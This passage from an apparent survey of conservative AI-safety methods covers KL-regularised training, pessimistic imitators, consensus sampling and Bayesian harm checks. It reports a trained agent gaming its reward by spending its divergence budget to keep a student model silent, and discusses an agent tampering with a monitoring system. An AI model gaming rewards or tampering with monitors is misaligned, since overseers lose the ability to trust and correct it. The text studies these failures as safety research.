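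Weaker adversaries sometimes failed. One type could only replay levels that had already come up, so it had few useful levels to choose from when these were very rare. Poor estimates of regret caused another failure. The adversary didn't know the best possible score in a level, so it used the highest score the mouse had achieved there. In the test-like levels of the third world, chests were scarce and the mouse seldom did well by chance, so the regret estimates were too low. Training with the adversary that could edit levels then worked less well than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this problem by averaging a regret estimate over all the states in a run instead of using only the first, and reports better results for both learnt level generators and replay.

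Even an accurate regret figure doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 and the trained agent achieves 70, a regret of 30. The agent has helped if the world without it would be worth 60, but has done harm if that world would be worth 95. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore measure from this no-agent baseline. They grade harm by how far the result falls from the baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They reject the worst possible outcome as a reference point because it corresponds to a malicious agent, while the usual concern is an agent that does damage in pursuit of something else.

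### Staying close to an imitator

Another way to make an agent cautious is to keep its behaviour close to that of people. Developers of language models often do this when they train a model for reward, by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and a base model that predicts human text. If people would never take some action, a policy that takes it has an infinite divergence from theirs. But the base model only approximates people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a good Bayesian approximation provides much weaker protection.

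Suppose a Bayesian predictor gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that people behave normally until a certain new kind of event occurs, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. No data can refute this hypothesis before the event. When the event occurs, a reward-maximising agent can start acting on it. If no other hypothesis allows the agent's first action, that action has a probability of 0.001 and uses up ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats of divergence. The predictor treats the action as evidence, as a posterior mixture policy does, so the hypothesis now has all the weight. If it predicts each later action with certainty, those actions add no divergence.

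Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The divergence that a nearly reward-maximising policy needs depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the triggering event. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

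They then looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The trained agent played a teacher, the base model played the student, and the reward was a separate classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. It learnt to say nothing, because silence from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its budget at the start, after which the base model predicted that the silence would continue.

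A budget of 10 nats lets an agent settle on behaviour to which the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps replying with silence. The base model beat the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of GPT-3.5's transcript comparisons and the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget.

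The experiment covers six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learnt too little. It supports the claim that an optimiser can easily redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour. It doesn't test whether the policies with the highest rewards are usually simple, which the theorem also requires.

### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces the mixture's average with a minimum. Its imitator ranks hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining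 probability.

In the coin level, suppose α is 0.1, so the imitator keeps both the hypothesis that the demonstrator is after C and the hypothesis that the demonstrator is after R. Where both predict a jump over an obstacle, the imitator jumps. At the fork, one predicts left and the other right, so the minimum for each direction is 0 and the imitator always asks. With the noisy policies, each direction has a minimum of 0.1, and the imitator asks 80% of the time. If the demonstrator goes left, the weight on R falls from 0.4 to about 0.07. R then drops out of the top set, and the imitator follows the policy for C without asking. Only the demonstrator's actions change the weights, so the imitator can't raise the weight on a goal by acting on it.

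An averaging agent asks for help only if it expects the benefit of the answer to outweigh the burden of asking, whereas this imitator asks because its rule leaves it with no action to take, however confident its average prediction is.

The main guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator correctly. If that hypothesis has prior weight *w*, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. As long as it does, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It also asks less and less often, because the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value. If the environment treats both of them alike, events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, but this bound is loose because it falls only slowly as an event becomes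 rarer under the demonstrator.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 hypotheses about how the travel agent chooses. It made 487 requests for help on average over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs. But the hypotheses always included the travel agent's actual way of choosing, which is hard to arrange outside a toy example.

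Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the base model when training for reward. Since the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator would never take remains forbidden, even in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute or closely approximate such an imitator for a language model. The agent may also sometimes find every action forbidden, and the restriction could prevent it from finding good strategies that no person would have tried.

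The earlier agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, plans for reward instead of imitating. It collects its most probable models of the world until they cover more than a chosen share of the posterior, then maximises the worst expected reward among them. If we apply this rule to the coin level's goals, a share of 50% includes only C, so the agent goes left, while a share of 95% includes both goals, so it takes the middle route. Cohen and Hutter prove that with a large enough share and a mentor to ask, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given class, even if the designers never specified that event. In the long run, it also does at least as well as the mentor. However, they cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

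Agreement between separately trained models can serve the same purpose. Suppose two language models give a harmful output a probability of 0.001 and a third gives it 0.3. Picking a model at random produces the output about 10% of the time. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also draw an output from a random model, but then accept it with a probability equal to

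average of the *s* lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities

Here *s* is the number of models that the designer expects to be safe. With *s* = 2, the system produces the harmful output with probability 0.001 per attempt. If the system abstains after ten failed attempts, the overall risk is at most 1%, ten times that of the two safe models. The designer doesn't need to know which models are safe or be able to recognise a harmful output. But even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same text, in which case the system mostly abstains. The method also fails if all the models share a fault. For example, if every network in an ensemble has learnt to head right instead of going for the coin, they will all select the move to the right.

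*CIVeX* (2026) applies a unanimity rule to language agents that change computer systems, for example by restarting a service or moving a database. The agent may act only if the action looks beneficial under every candidate account of what causes what, after allowing for estimation error. This keeps the probability of a harmful action below a chosen limit, provided the true account is among the candidates.

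### Bounding the chance of harm

A separate check can apply the worst-case rule to an agent that is not itself cautious. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the experts' predictions can hide a minority's correct warning, but the highest prediction of harm is at least as high as that of the expert who is right.

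Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The first two give an action no chance of causing harm, and the third gives it a 100% chance. The average chance of harm is 1%, so a check that rejects actions above 5% allows it. A worst-case check rejects the action if the third theory is among those it considers. Bengio and colleagues choose which theories to consider by using the same top set as the pessimistic imitator. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory in the set is never below the true chance.

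A rival theory may also fit the data as well as the true one. One theory might record harm when it happens, and another when the monitoring system reports it. They make the same predictions as long as the monitoring works, just as C and R do in training levels. With a small enough α, the top set probably contains both theories until the monitoring first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the monitoring system as harmful, the check can reject the first attempt to tamper.

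Bengio and colleagues tested such checks on an agent that chose between ten slot machines for up to 25 steps. It favoured machines that it expected to pay well, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. There were 1,024 hypotheses about the payouts. Over 10,000 runs, a worst-case check with a very small α rejected nearly everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the check seldom rejected anything, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, the worst-case check performed much like one that used the average prediction.

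The average check also prevented all deaths when its rejection threshold was low enough. In this experiment the agent's prior matched the way the payouts were drawn, which is the best case for averaging. At higher thresholds, the agent often died under the average check, while the worst-case check with a very small α still rejected almost everything. A limit of 10% risk per step allows a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 steps, and even a check that knew the true payouts allowed many deaths at that limit.

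Later work by some of the same researchers relies on the average and adds a reference point. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the chance of harm from releasing an answer and from withholding it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. They argue that their training method is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. But their guarantee is relative to the posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers to which the posterior assigns too little probability. It also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data, which the worst-case bound attempted to guard against.

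### The price of counting more hypotheses

These guarantees all hold only if the set contains the correct hypothesis, which pushes designers towards large sets. Suppose the correct goal is complicated and has a prior weight of one in a million. To keep it in the top set with 99% probability, the theorem requires α to be below one in 100 million. The agent must then satisfy many other hypotheses that are just as improbable. If each of 100 hypotheses independently ruled out 5% of harmless actions, only 0.6% of those actions would pass all 100.

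More data reduces objections only if it bears on the action in question. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate that such actions are safe. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect that it will be necessary to ask the designer follow-up questions.

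A single outlier can also determine the choice. If one of 1,000 sampled reward functions assigns −1,000 to a patch of grass, a robot following the worst-case rule will go far out of its way to avoid grass, even if grass doesn't affect the reward under the other 999. Rescaling the reward functions limits this effect but brings back the problem of choosing a common scale.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) uses a rule between the average and the worst case. It averages only over the worst part of the posterior, so an outlier with little weight has a limited effect. In the coin level, let *q* be the share of the posterior included in this average. For any *q* above 0.4, going left is worth (*q* − 0.4) / *q*, because it scores 0 under R, which has 40% of the weight. The middle route is worth 0.5 for every *q*. The agent therefore takes the middle route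 if *q* is below 0.8 and goes left if it is above. In the paper's setting, this pessimism fades as data accumulate, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. In the coin level it wouldn't fade, because no observation distinguishes C from R.

None of these rules protects a goal that is missing from the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features it observes. If those features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably none of the sums would come close to what the designer wanted. Agreement among the goals in the set can even lead the agent to do damage. Suppose the designer of the coin level also wants the agent to keep off a flower bed that lies across the middle route, but neither C nor R includes this. The worst-case agent tramples the flower bed every time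 because it takes the middle route, while the averaging agent goes left and happens to miss it.
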